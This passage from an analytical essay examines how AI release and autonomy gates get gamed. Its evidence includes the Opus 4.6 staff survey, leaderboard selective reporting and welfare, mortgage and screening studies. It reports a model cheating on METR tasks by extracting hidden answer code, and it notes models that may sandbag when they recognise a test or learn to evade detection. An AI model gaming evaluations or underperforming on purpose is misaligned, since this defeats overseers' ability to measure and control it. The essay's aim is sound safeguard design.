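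Five of the 16 had first given a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no evidence of strong pressure in these conversations, but it had seen only summaries of them. It also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question afterwards. Contacting only the people who gave the worrying answer could move the count in only one direction. To avoid this, Anthropic could have asked all 16 to explain their answers, since some of the other 11 may also have misunderstood the question.

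The survey's wording may also have encouraged low estimates. In the survey, Anthropic told employees that their answers would be one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached the next safety level, and a heading above the key question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Sixteen people is a small sample. Even if none of them had ever disagreed, and Anthropic had picked them at random, about one in six of its staff could still have held the opposite view. METR also doubts that employees can judge such things accurately, because developers in its own experiments estimated AI's effect on their work poorly.

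Other critics worried about who was answering. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who didn't expect the model to be dangerous but thought the process looked flimsy. He pointed to possible groupthink and social pressure among employees assessing their own company's product. The research on overrides supports part of this concern. The employees had valuable private information from working with the model, but they had no record of past forecasts to show whether they used it well. Anthropic could hardly have known whether they were like the best tenth of bail judges or like the rest.

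Anthropic's conclusion was probably still right. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it based this on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of such automation. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Much of the evidence that convinced METR didn't exist when Anthropic released the model, so that evidence can't justify the release decision.

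The survey also mattered less than it seems, because crossing this threshold wouldn't have required a pause. Anthropic already applied the necessary ASL-3 security to the model, so it would only have needed to add the written case about reduced risks. It published a report on the risk of sabotage on 10 February, shortly after the launch, partly to avoid depending on such a subjective judgement. It could have gone further and treated the model as over the threshold once the tests stopped being informative. A rule that allowed overrides only towards caution would have had this effect, because the survey couldn't then have kept the model's level down.

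That rule would be much harder to follow if crossing the threshold meant a long pause, as with Anthropic's old higher levels, and a second reviewer would then be more useful. METR only partly filled this role, because it began its official review in March, after the release, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto and made no redactions. A reviewer meant to affect a release needs the evidence before launch and the freedom to publish a disagreement.

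METR recommends that the survey include more respondents, use neutral wording, and offer either an option for a chance below 1 per cent or a free choice of percentage. Anthropic could also ask for forecasts that it can check later, such as the chance that the model will complete a particular week-long project without help by a given date. It could then score each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gave a 40 per cent chance to an event that didn't happen would score 0.16, and someone who gave it 5 per cent would score 0.0025. Better forecasters would have lower average scores over many questions, but with only a few questions per model, it would take several releases to tell skill from luck.

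## Gaming of the score and how to detect it

Developers and operators can change the score before it reaches the reviewers who can override the gate. Computer scientists study this as *strategic classification*, in which one side publishes a rule for sorting cases and the other side adjusts its cases to suit the rule.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the gaming of a decision rule as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes the rule, and Contestant may then alter a case, at a cost, before Jury applies it. Jury wants to classify each case as it was before any alteration. The paper's opening example is a school that could select pupils by the number of books their parents own, which predicts success. Parents who know the rule can buy books that nobody reads.

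If a case already passes, Contestant leaves it alone. Otherwise, Contestant looks for the easiest change that would make it pass, and makes it only if passing is worth the effort.

### How far people will move a score

Suppose passing is worth *B* to a developer and changing the score by one point costs *k*. A developer who is *d* points on the wrong side of the threshold gains by crossing it if *kd* < *B*, or *d* < *B*/*k*. Every developer who would otherwise fail by less than *B*/*k* points therefore changes their score enough to pass.

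Suppose a launch is worth $1 million, lowering the risk score costs $100,000 a point, and a gate stops every model that scores 50 or more. Developers will then lower a score by up to 10 points to pass. A developer at 53 pays about $300,000 to get under the threshold and still gains about $700,000. A developer at 63 would have to pay about $1.3 million, which is more than the launch is worth, and so leaves the score unchanged.

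Developers lower their scores no further than necessary, so the altered scores pile up just below 50. If there are two models at every point from 0 to 100, and the 20 models between 50 and 60 all move just below the threshold, the band from 49 to 50 holds 22 models instead of 2, and the ten points above the threshold are empty. Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025), in *When In Doubt, Abstain*, derive the same pattern for a single score when the cost rises with the square of the distance. How far developers move their scores depends on how the cost grows with distance. If the launch were worth four times as much, they would move their scores four times as far at a constant cost per point, but only twice as far under the squared cost.

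The pile-up also changes what a score means. Before the gate, a model that scored 49.5 had a true risk of about 49.5. Now 20 of the 22 models in that band have a true risk between 50 and 60. This is Goodhart's law, which Hardt and colleagues state as "If a measure becomes the public's goal, it is no longer a good measure." They consider secrecy a weak defence, because details leak and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions.

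An autonomy gate can be very easy to game. If an agent needs approval for purchases of $5,000 or more, its user can split a $12,000 order into three orders of $4,000. The cost *k* of splitting is close to zero, so users can place even very large orders without approval.

### Why a stricter threshold also punishes the honest

A regulator who expects gaming can set the threshold lower. Suppose models with a true score of 50 or more are dangerous and the rest are harmless. The table shows what happens to the 200 models in the example under three thresholds.

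| Threshold | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that have to pay | Total they pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 0 | $0 |
| 45 | 10 | 10 | $2.5 million |
| 40 | 0 | 20 | $10 million |

With the threshold at 40, the gate again sorts every model correctly, because no dangerous model is within 10 points of it. But developers of harmless models that score between 40 and 50 now have to game the score to pass. This costs them $250,000 for each of the first ten dangerous models stopped and $750,000 for each of the next ten. Either amount is low if a dangerous model could cause a catastrophe, but could be too high if the gate only controls routine agent actions.

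In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define *social burden* as the average cost of passing for those who deserve to pass. They prove, for a broad class of costs, that a stricter threshold never lowers this burden, and that making the gate more accurate than it is with a threshold that ignores gaming always raises it. They think the best threshold will usually lie between that one and the one that resists gaming most.

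The burden also falls unevenly. Suppose two companies will each spend up to $1 million to lower a model's score, which costs the large one $50,000 a point and the small one $200,000. With the threshold at 40, the large company can get models with true scores up to 60 through the gate, and the small company only those up to 45. If models are dangerous only above 50, the gate passes some of the large company's dangerous models and stops some of the small company's harmless ones. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) shows that both errors occur in its model whenever one group's costs are higher, even if the gatekeeper knows the costs and chooses the best single rule for everyone. It also finds that subsidising the group with higher costs can benefit only the gatekeeper and leave both groups worse off.

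A gate can instead leave scores close to the threshold undecided. Suppose it passes models below 40, stops those above 60 and sends the rest to outside testers. A developer with a true score of 53 would have to pay $1.3 million to avoid the testers, so gaming the score would no longer be worth the money. A developer with a harmless model at 45 can accept the outside test instead of paying $500,000 to avoid it. In Alkarmi and colleagues' worked example, the best undecided zone extends as far as people are willing to move their scores, provided that leaving a case undecided is less than half as bad as deciding it wrongly. For an AI release, this would work only if the outside testers examined something harder to change than the original score.

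### When the same incentive produces real improvement

A developer can also lower a risk score by making the model safer. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) analyzes a setting where people can manipulate a score, improve what it measures, or do nothing. In that setting, manipulation takes less effort, but improvement tends to move the score further, and nobody knows in advance exactly how far either will move it.

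Suppose again that a launch is worth $1 million. Manipulation costs $200,000 and lowers the score by 0 to 10 points. Retraining the model without hazardous material costs $500,000 and lowers the score by 10 to 20 points. Every value in each range is equally likely. A developer one point above the threshold expects to gain $700,000 from manipulation, which works nine times in ten, and $500,000 from retraining, which always works. At five points above, manipulation works only half the time, so its expected gain falls to $300,000, while the gain from retraining is unchanged. Developers less than 3 points above the threshold therefore manipulate the score, those between 3 and 15 points above it retrain, and those further above do nothing.

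The gate's designer can shift this balance. If new test tasks halved the effect of manipulation, only developers within 1.5 points would still choose it. If manipulation cost as much as retraining, nobody would. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find that a gatekeeper who anticipates these responses sets a stricter threshold, which leads more people to improve. This qualifies the case against strict thresholds, because some of the money people spend on passing then improves safety. For example, Anthropic built its weapons filters to meet its own standard.

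### Repeated testing and weak elicitation

A developer can distort a score unintentionally by retesting a model until it passes. In the earlier test with a limit of 0.50 and a random error of 0.05, the safety margin lowered the line for action to 0.418, so a model exactly at the limit passes a single test 5 per cent of the time. The chance that it fails all five of five independent tests is 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent, so it passes at least one 23 per cent of the time. With 14 tests, it is more likely than not to pass at least once.

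Staff may have a good reason for every new test, such as a crashed run, a bug in the scoring, or a slightly newer version of the model. But the results become biased if staff look for such reasons only after a bad result and stop testing after a good one.

To bring the chance that a model at the limit passes at least one of five tests back to 5 per cent, the line has to move down to 0.384, where the model passes each test about 1 per cent of the time. This again penalises developers who test only once. A harmless model with a true score of 0.40 fails a single test at the new line about 63 per cent of the time, but fails all five only about 10 per cent of the time.

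Averaging all five results, rather than picking the best, makes the gate more accurate. The average has a random error of about 0.022, so the line can rise to 0.463 while a model at the limit still passes 5 per cent of the time. The harmless model then fails about 0.2 per cent of the time. These figures assume that each test uses different tasks. Five runs on the same 100 tasks would have partly correlated errors, so both picking the best and averaging would have a smaller effect.

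Under-elicitation is another way to get a low score. Most gaming uses resources, but here *k* can be negative because short prompts, few tools and brief test runs save money. Deliberate under-elicitation is also hard to distinguish from an honest lack of time. A better scaffold more than doubled Claude Opus 4.6's result on one test, and evaluators who had never tried that scaffold could have reported the lower figure in good faith.

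Repeated testing compounds the effect of bias. With the bias of 0.08 from the earlier example, a model at the limit has a 96 per cent chance of passing at least one of five tests when the line is 0.418, compared with 48 per cent for a single test. With the line at 0.384, the chance of passing at least one of five is still 74 per cent. A model may also lower its own score by deliberately performing badly when it recognises a test.

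### Poverty scores in Colombia

Some of the clearest evidence of gaming around a threshold comes from welfare programmes, where researchers can examine millions of scores. In the 1990s, Colombia began scoring families from 0 (poorest) to 100, using interviews about their housing, utilities, education, income and family members. Urban families with a score of 47 or below could get subsidised health insurance. The national government supplied the questionnaire and the software, but local officials ran the interviews and processed the answers.

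*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined the records of about 18 million people in urban areas from 1994 to 2003. Sometime after July 1997, the government gave local officials the formula for the score. From 1998, many more people scored just below the threshold of 47 than just above it, and the gap widened over the following years. The paper found no clear jump at the threshold before then. In that earlier period, when much of the public thought an interview was enough to qualify, some local politicians instead conducted many interviews just before elections.

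Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers. The results mostly matched, which suggests that people had usually falsified the answers and not the final score. They then looked for families whose answers gave almost exactly the same results as another family's in the same municipality and month. They identified about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers in the places and months where this was most common. Of these, 97 per cent had scores below 47, compared with about half the people in a national survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods in a single day and gave all of them a score of 31.

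Household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, which gave nobody a reason to cheat, showed no jump at 47, so economic changes probably didn't cause the pile-up. Officials also hadn't shifted their interviews towards poorer neighbourhoods. Manipulation was greater where mayoral elections were closer, so each extra vote mattered more. It seemed less common in places with more newspaper readers and community organisations, where officials were more likely to get caught. Both patterns fit the formula, since closer elections raise *B* and scrutiny raises *k*. The evidence of manipulation is strong, but it doesn't show who changed each family's answers, because interviewees could also lie.

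### Lending around a credit score of 620

US mortgage lending shows that people may respond to a threshold without changing the score. Lenders use FICO scores, which mostly lie between 500 and 800 and are higher for safer borrowers. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages, cautioned against lending to borrowers with scores below 620.

Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2008), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, studied more than a million home loans from 2001 to 2006 that lenders had sold to be bundled into securities. Among loans requiring little documentation from the borrower, more than twice as many were just above a credit score of 620 as just below it. The loans above the line should have been slightly safer, but they were 10 to 25 per cent more likely to default within two years. The average default rate was about 5 per cent.

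According to Keys and colleagues, lenders could sell a loan more easily if the borrower scored 621 rather than 619, so they had less reason to investigate things the score leaves out, such as whether the higher-scoring borrower's income was stable. Full-documentation loans support this explanation. Twice as many of them appeared just above a cutoff of 600 as just below it, but defaults did not differ significantly, presumably because the documents already contained most of what a lender needed to know.

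Keys and colleagues also considered whether borrowers had raised their scores. Laws against predatory lending in New Jersey and Georgia made loans harder to sell, and the jump at 620 shrank while the states enforced them strictly. The jump returned quickly after the states repealed the laws, whereas borrowers usually need three to six months to improve a score, so a change in the lenders' conduct explains the pattern better.

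Bubb and Kaufman (2011) disagree with Keys and colleagues about why the lenders changed their conduct. In the published version of their argument, *Securitization and moral hazard* (2014), they trace the cutoffs to guidelines for the lenders themselves. They also found that lenders changed their screening at these cutoffs even where the chance of selling the loan stayed the same. If lenders screen applicants below 620 more strictly just to follow the guidelines, the loans below the line will be fewer and safer, whether or not anyone intends to sell them. Keys and colleagues replied that Bubb and Kaufman had wrongly combined loans sold to private buyers with loans sold to the government-sponsored companies.

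The dispute matters for judging whether the sale of mortgages made lenders careless, but both sides accept that lenders screened less strictly above the line. Something similar could happen at an AI gate if staff closely examine every model above the threshold but approve those just below it after a quick look. The approved models may then turn out to be more dangerous than the ones examined closely, even if every score is accurate.

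### Selective reporting on an AI leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by asking users to compare the answers of two anonymous models. A high rank brings publicity, so companies have a reason to care about small differences in score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025 and found that the organisers let some companies test many versions in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in the month before it released Llama 4.

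Singh and colleagues tried the method themselves by submitting the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance can easily explain the difference. If those margins are 95 per cent intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

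Submitting different versions of a model can produce larger gains. Two versions of another model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. Part of such a gain may be genuine, because the company may have found a better version. But the organisers didn't guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use. A release gate with the same loophole could approve one model while the company released another.

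The size of the advantage is uncertain. Singh and colleagues describe their simulation inconsistently. In one place they say that testing ten versions raises the score by about 100 points, and in another that testing twenty raises it by about 50. Several of them work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. But the basic effect doesn't depend on the simulation, because the highest of several noisy scores is too high on average. A developer who wants to appear below a capability threshold could just as easily choose the lowest score.

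Access to the leaderboard's data gave companies another way to raise their scores. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of this data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70 per cent, its win rate on a closely related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The model improved little on other tasks, so most of the gain was specific to the kind of test it had trained for.

### How METR scored GPT-5.6 Sol

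The rules for scoring a test can matter as much as the choice of which result to report. METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need. It doesn't measure how long the model can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

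GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden methods. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate depended on how METR counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
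|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

A gate that stopped models with an estimate above 50 hours would let GPT-5.6 Sol through under the standard method and stop it under either alternative. None of the three methods is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might also be able to solve it properly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success may credit the model with an ability it lacks. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

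METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It judged that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, mainly because of other benchmark results and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was more sensible than relying on one of the estimates, but OpenAI had supplied the benchmark results. OpenAI also reviewed METR's post and could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

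### Compute thresholds

It is still unclear whether developers deliberately keep training runs just below legal compute thresholds. A developer just above the EU's threshold could avoid the extra duties by trimming its run slightly. This would be gaming, because the risk would stay nearly the same.

A company planning to use ten times as much compute would have to accept a much weaker model to get below the same threshold, so the largest developers have little reason to try. Any clustering is more likely among developers whose planned runs were already close to the threshold. California's higher threshold could affect a different group of developers.

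A study would need the developers' own records. If an outside estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, it couldn't show whether a run used 0.9 or 1.1 times 10²⁵ FLOP. Researchers would also have to compare runs from before and after the law, because a developer might stop just below a round number due to budget or hardware. The Colombian results show that people may cluster below a threshold when they can control the score, but not how often AI developers do so.

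### Looking for a pile-up in the scores

The simplest check is to count the cases just below and just above the threshold. If nobody has reacted to it, the two numbers should be similar. Suppose an operator requires approval for purchases of $5,000 or more and finds 120 purchases in the $100 band below the limit but only 40 in the band above. Chance is very unlikely to explain that difference, but sellers' preference for prices such as $4,999 might. The operator should therefore compare these counts with counts from before the rule. Camacho and Conover made a similar comparison, using surveys that gave nobody a reason to cheat.

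Release gates have far fewer cases. With ten models near the threshold, nine or more would fall below it by chance about 1 per cent of the time, and seven or more 17 per cent of the time. Nine would therefore be suspicious, but seven would be weak evidence. Random error in the test can also spread out a pile-up, because developers can't control their scores exactly.

Scores can pile up at a threshold without gaming. Developers who make their models safer also have a reason to stop just below the threshold, and in the mortgage data the number of loans jumped although the borrowers' scores were probably genuine. A count of scores near the threshold can also miss gaming, as it would have missed the 45,000 Colombians who scored 31 when the threshold was 47. When people can invent all the answers at once, a very low score may be no harder to get than one just below the threshold. Searching for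 repeated answers was a better way to find these cases.

### Comparing outcomes on either side

An operator can also check whether cases just below the threshold turn out better than those just above it, as their scores predict. Researchers call this comparison a *regression discontinuity* when they use it to measure the effect of crossing a threshold. A sudden rise in harm just below the threshold would suggest that people had altered the scores or had stopped checking approved cases carefully.

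This check can reveal a problem that isn't visible in the scores, as it did in the mortgage data, but it doesn't identify the cause. Keys and colleagues examined the same kind of jump as Bubb and Kaufman but explained it differently. Camacho and Conover warn that when people have sorted themselves around a threshold, researchers can't measure the programme's effect by comparing people on the two sides, because the two groups were already different.

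It also needs a lot of data. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between harm rates of 5 and 6 per cent, an operator would need about 8,000 cases on each side of the threshold. A company with many agents might collect that many, but it can't observe what blocked actions would have done. A developer can't use this method to check a gate against catastrophes, because it will never release thousands of models near the threshold.

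### New tasks, fixed attempts and separate scores

Retesting a model on tasks that the developer hasn't seen can reveal that the developer trained it for the original test. For example, a model that was taught to fail a known set of biology questions may do much better on new ones. But with 100 tasks in each test, chance could plausibly explain a difference of less than about 0.14 between the two scores, so a manipulation that lowered the score by 0.08 would usually go undetected. With 400 tasks in each test, that figure falls to about 0.07.

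New tasks may also be harder or easier by accident, so testers should run an unaltered reference model on both the old and new tasks. The retest won't reveal weak elicitation if the testers use the same poor prompts and tools, so they need their own budget for elicitation and access to a version of the model without its usual safeguards. They should also interpret a drop in cheating with care. METR warns that if future models misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection.

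Fixing the number of attempts in advance prevents a developer from testing until the model passes. The developer should also decide beforehand which failures justify a new run and how to score cheating. Singh and colleagues suggest that the leaderboard allow each company to test at most three versions at a time and publish every score permanently. For a release gate, publishing every score is more important than limiting the number of versions, because a model at the limit that passes a single test 5 per cent of the time would pass 14 per cent of the time if the developer could choose the best of three.

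A limit on attempts is easy to evade if each slightly altered model counts as new. The rule should treat closely related versions as one model and require the developer to release the version that passed. The rule also can't cover tests that the developer runs but never discloses. If those tests use the same tasks as the official one, the developer can still pick a favourable version before the first recorded attempt.

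A gate can also require a model to pass on several measures. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes scoring each deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. Each score must reach its own threshold, and in safety-critical uses the lower end of its confidence interval must reach it too. The proposal has one author and has not been trialled.

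Separate thresholds can make gaming more expensive. In the original example, a developer 4 points short on one score would pay $400,000 to pass, but a developer 4 points short on three scores would pay $1.2 million, more than the launch was worth. However, harmless models also fail more often. A harmless model with a 5 per cent chance of failing each of five independent scores has a 23 per cent chance of failing at least one. The extra scores also give little protection if one trick changes them all. Weak elicitation could lower a model's measured ability in biology, cyberattacks and sabotage at once, and the developer would save money on all three tests.

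## How a gate changes the mix of cases and what that does to the figures

A gate can make the figures on both sides of the threshold misleading, even if nobody games the score. As soon as the gate is in use, its rule sends easy cases to the machine and hard ones to people, which is *sorting*. *Selection* comes later, as people change which cases they take on, how they divide up a task, or which channel they use for it. Both change the mix of cases, so an error rate can rise or fall even when neither the people nor the machine has become better or worse at the work.

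An operator can usually correct for sorting, because it depends on a score that the operator has recorded. Selection is harder to correct for, because people often choose cases using information that the score doesn't include.

### Why unchanged reviewers look worse

In the earlier example, an agent performs 10,000 actions a week, of which 28 are harmful. Suppose reviewers always catch 70 per cent of the harmful actions they see. Without a gate, they review everything and miss 8.4 harmful actions a week, so 0.084 per cent of reviewed actions cause harm. With the gate, the 9,000 safest actions run without review, and reviewers see only the other 1,000, which include 19 harmful actions. They miss 5.7 of these, so 0.57 per cent of reviewed actions cause harm, compared with 0.10 per cent of automated actions.

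A manager who looked only at these totals would think that the reviewers had become nearly seven times worse and were almost six times worse than the machine. If the manager then automated the other 1,000 actions, harmful actions getting through each week would rise from 14.7 to 28.

The table separates the actions by risk band and gives the share of actions in each band that cause harm.

| Chance of harm before review | Reviewed, no gate | Reviewed, with gate | Automated, with gate |
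|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.03% | – | 0.10% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.3% | – |
| 10% | 3% | 3% | – |
| All bands | 0.084% | 0.57% | 0.10% |

Within each band, the reviewers' rate is the same as before. In the only band that both people and the machine have handled, people let through less than a third as much harm as the machine does. The machine looks safer in the totals because it gets only the safest actions. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

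The totals can also fail to show a real improvement. If reviewers had more time for each case under the gate and caught 90 per cent of harmful actions, 0.19 per cent of reviewed actions would still cause harm, more than twice the rate before the gate.

Other common measures overstate the reviewers' performance. Suppose the reviewers also wrongly stop 5 per cent of harmless actions. Without the gate, 3.8 per cent of the actions they stop are harmful. With it, 21 per cent are, so the same reviewers look more than five times better. Even the catch rate can change if harm is easier to catch in some bands than in others. If reviewers catch 50 per cent of the harm in the safest band, 70 per cent in the middle one and 90 per cent in the riskiest, their overall catch rate rises from 71 to 81 per cent when the gate removes the safest band.

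To get a single fair figure, an operator can apply each reviewer's rate in each risk band to the same overall mix of cases. This works only for bands in which the reviewer still has cases. After the gate, nobody reviews the safest band, so the reviewers' rate there gradually goes out of date. The operator can keep it current by sending a small random share of those actions to people for review.

The operator should also keep counting total harm, which rises from 8.4 to 14.7 actions a week under the gate. This increase is real, and the operator has accepted it to avoid spending $36,000 a week on reviewing the safest actions.

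### Sorting in breast screening

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested a gate that sorts breast screening cases by an AI risk score. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the standard screening group, two radiologists read every examination. In the AI group, an AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score, and in riskier cases the system also marked suspicious areas. A person always decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

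Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, reported results for the first 80,000 women.

| | Examinations | Cancers found per 1,000 | Recalls that found cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard screening, two readers | 40,024 | 5.1 | 24.8% |
| AI score of 10, two readers | 2,875 | 72.3 | 50.0% |
| AI score of 1 to 9, one reader | 36,815 | 1.0 | 8.2% |

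The same 16 radiologists worked in both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's examinations to read. Compared with standard screening, the detection rate was four fifths lower in the single-reader examinations and fourteen times as high in those with a score of 10. These differences come almost entirely from sorting the examinations by score.

Comparing readers within a score would help, but a score of 10 covers very different cases. The system flagged the riskiest 1 per cent or so of all examinations as "extra high risk", and readers found cancer in 278 per 1,000 of these. They found it in about 30 per 1,000 of the other examinations that scored 10. A radiologist who happened to read more of the flagged examinations would therefore look much better than a colleague, even within that score. Narrower bands reduce this problem but leave fewer cases in each. Among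 the 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7, readers found only six cancers, far too few to compare individual radiologists.

The trial also can't show whether, in low-scoring examinations, one reader with the AI finds as many cancers as two readers without it, because the researchers didn't score the standard group's examinations. They kept the images and could score them later. An operator can avoid this gap by scoring every action for a few weeks before turning the gate on, which gives a baseline for each score band.

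Random assignment allows a comparison of the two systems as a whole, whatever happened within them. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across all participants, 6.4 cancers were found per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.0 without it. With the AI, radiologists did 44.2 per cent fewer readings, and the false-positive rate was almost the same.

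A higher detection rate doesn't show how many cancers the gate let through, so researchers also count *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a screening finds nothing and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's final screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it. They had decided in advance to accept up to 20 per cent more with the AI. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more, so the gate stayed within that limit, but the result doesn't establish that it reduced interval cancers. Screening with the AI caught 80.5 per cent of known cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for standard screening, and both correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without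 cancer.

This is strong evidence that a gate can save a lot of human work without letting more harm through. But it comes from one screening centre, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists, and *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that the trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble. The trial also tested the sorting, the visible scores and the marks together, so its results don't show how much each contributed. The operator of an AI agent may not get as clear a result, because users can respond to a threshold and tumours can't.

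### Why reviewers miss rare cases

The example so far assumes that reviewers catch the same share of harmful actions whatever else is in their queue. People tend to miss things more often when those things are rare, so sorting may also change that share.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they planted 50 examinations with cancer and 50 without it in the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service. Cancer remained rare, rising from about 0.3 to 1 per cent of examinations, and no radiologist reported recognising a planted case. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the planted cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 examinations in a single session, so half the cases had cancer, and they missed only 12 per cent. At least one of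 the six found each of the cancers missed the first time.

False positives rose from 20 to 27 per cent, an increase too small to rule out chance. But it fits the idea that people report something suspicious more readily when they expect to find it.

The two conditions differed in more than the frequency of cancer. In the later session, the six radiologists knew they were in a study, and their decisions couldn't affect a patient. This could have made them more careful, though Evans and colleagues think radiologists should, if anything, be more motivated when they believe the patients are real. Laboratory studies avoid this problem by changing only the frequency. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* cites an experiment in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when targets appeared in half the trials, 16 per cent when they appeared in a tenth, and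 30 per cent when they appeared in one in a hundred. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes one proposed explanation, which is that people stop looking sooner when they rarely find anything.

In the running example, about one in 360 actions is harmful before the gate, compared with one in 53 of the actions that people review after it. If reviewers respond as people did in the laboratory, they will catch a larger share of harmful actions once the gate has removed the safest actions from review. A comparison within risk bands should show that this improvement is real.

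The MASAI researchers used this effect deliberately, showing radiologists the scores to make them slower to recall women with low-risk examinations and quicker to suspect cancer in high-risk ones. But the radiologists didn't simply follow the scores. They were told to recall women with extra-high-risk examinations unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, yet they recalled only 39 per cent of these women.

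Checking the low-risk cases is harder because problems are so rare among them. A radiologist reading examinations with scores of 1 to 7 found about one cancer in every 5,000. At 50 examinations an hour, the speed Lång and colleagues assumed, that is one cancer in 100 hours of reading. An auditor who checks an agent's automated actions may also go for days without finding a problem, and could miss one when it appears.

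Rarity may also partly explain why people caught so little in Anthropic's tester experiment, which had one dangerous command per session, and much more in Yan's study, where over a third of the actions went too far. The two studies' tasks differed in many other ways, so nobody can say how much of the gap comes from rarity.

### Surgeons and healthier patients

Selection can have more serious effects than sorting because it changes who gets treated. Researchers have studied it closely in heart surgery, where some US states publish how many patients die after operations at each hospital.

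New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990 and individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that a surgeon who took difficult cases wouldn't automatically look bad. Like a gate, the published rates gave surgeons a reason to avoid a bad result. In a survey of cardiac surgeons, 63 per cent said they had started accepting only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of the published rates.

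Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, checked whether this had happened using records of elderly patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania from 1987 to 1994 with changes in other states. They measured how ill patients were by the amount of hospital care each patient had received in the previous year.

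The study followed everyone who had bypass surgery and everyone admitted to a hospital with a heart attack. Surgeons can choose whom to operate on, but hospitals have little choice about which heart-attack patients to admit. If the scores had led surgeons to select healthier patients, the surgery group should have become healthier while the heart-attack group did not.

Dranove and colleagues found that after the states began publishing the scores, the illness of bypass patients fell by about 4 to 5 per cent relative to other states. Heart-attack patients showed no such fall, but they became more likely to have bypass surgery, by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points from a base of about 13 per cent. The whole increase was among those who hadn't been in hospital the year before.

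The effect on deaths depends on which group one counts.

| Group | Change in deaths within a year, relative to other states |
|---|---|
| Patients who had bypass surgery | Fell by 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points |
| All patients admitted with a heart attack | Rose by about 0.45 percentage points, with weak statistical support |

Earlier studies looked only at people who had surgery and concluded that the scores greatly improved care. Dranove and colleagues found a similar result with the same method, but attribute it to healthier patients, not better surgery. In the wider heart-attack group, sicker patients did worse. The share who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 per cent. Doctors were also less likely to give these patients another procedure to reopen blocked arteries.

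Some of the movement between hospitals may have helped patients. Bypass patients at teaching hospitals were about as ill as before, while those at other hospitals were 11 to 17 per cent healthier than before. Dranove and colleagues use teaching status as a rough sign of quality, so difficult cases may have been moving to hospitals better able to treat them. If an AI operator's most skilled reviewers take the hardest cases, those reviewers' error rates may rise while the system as a whole gets safer.

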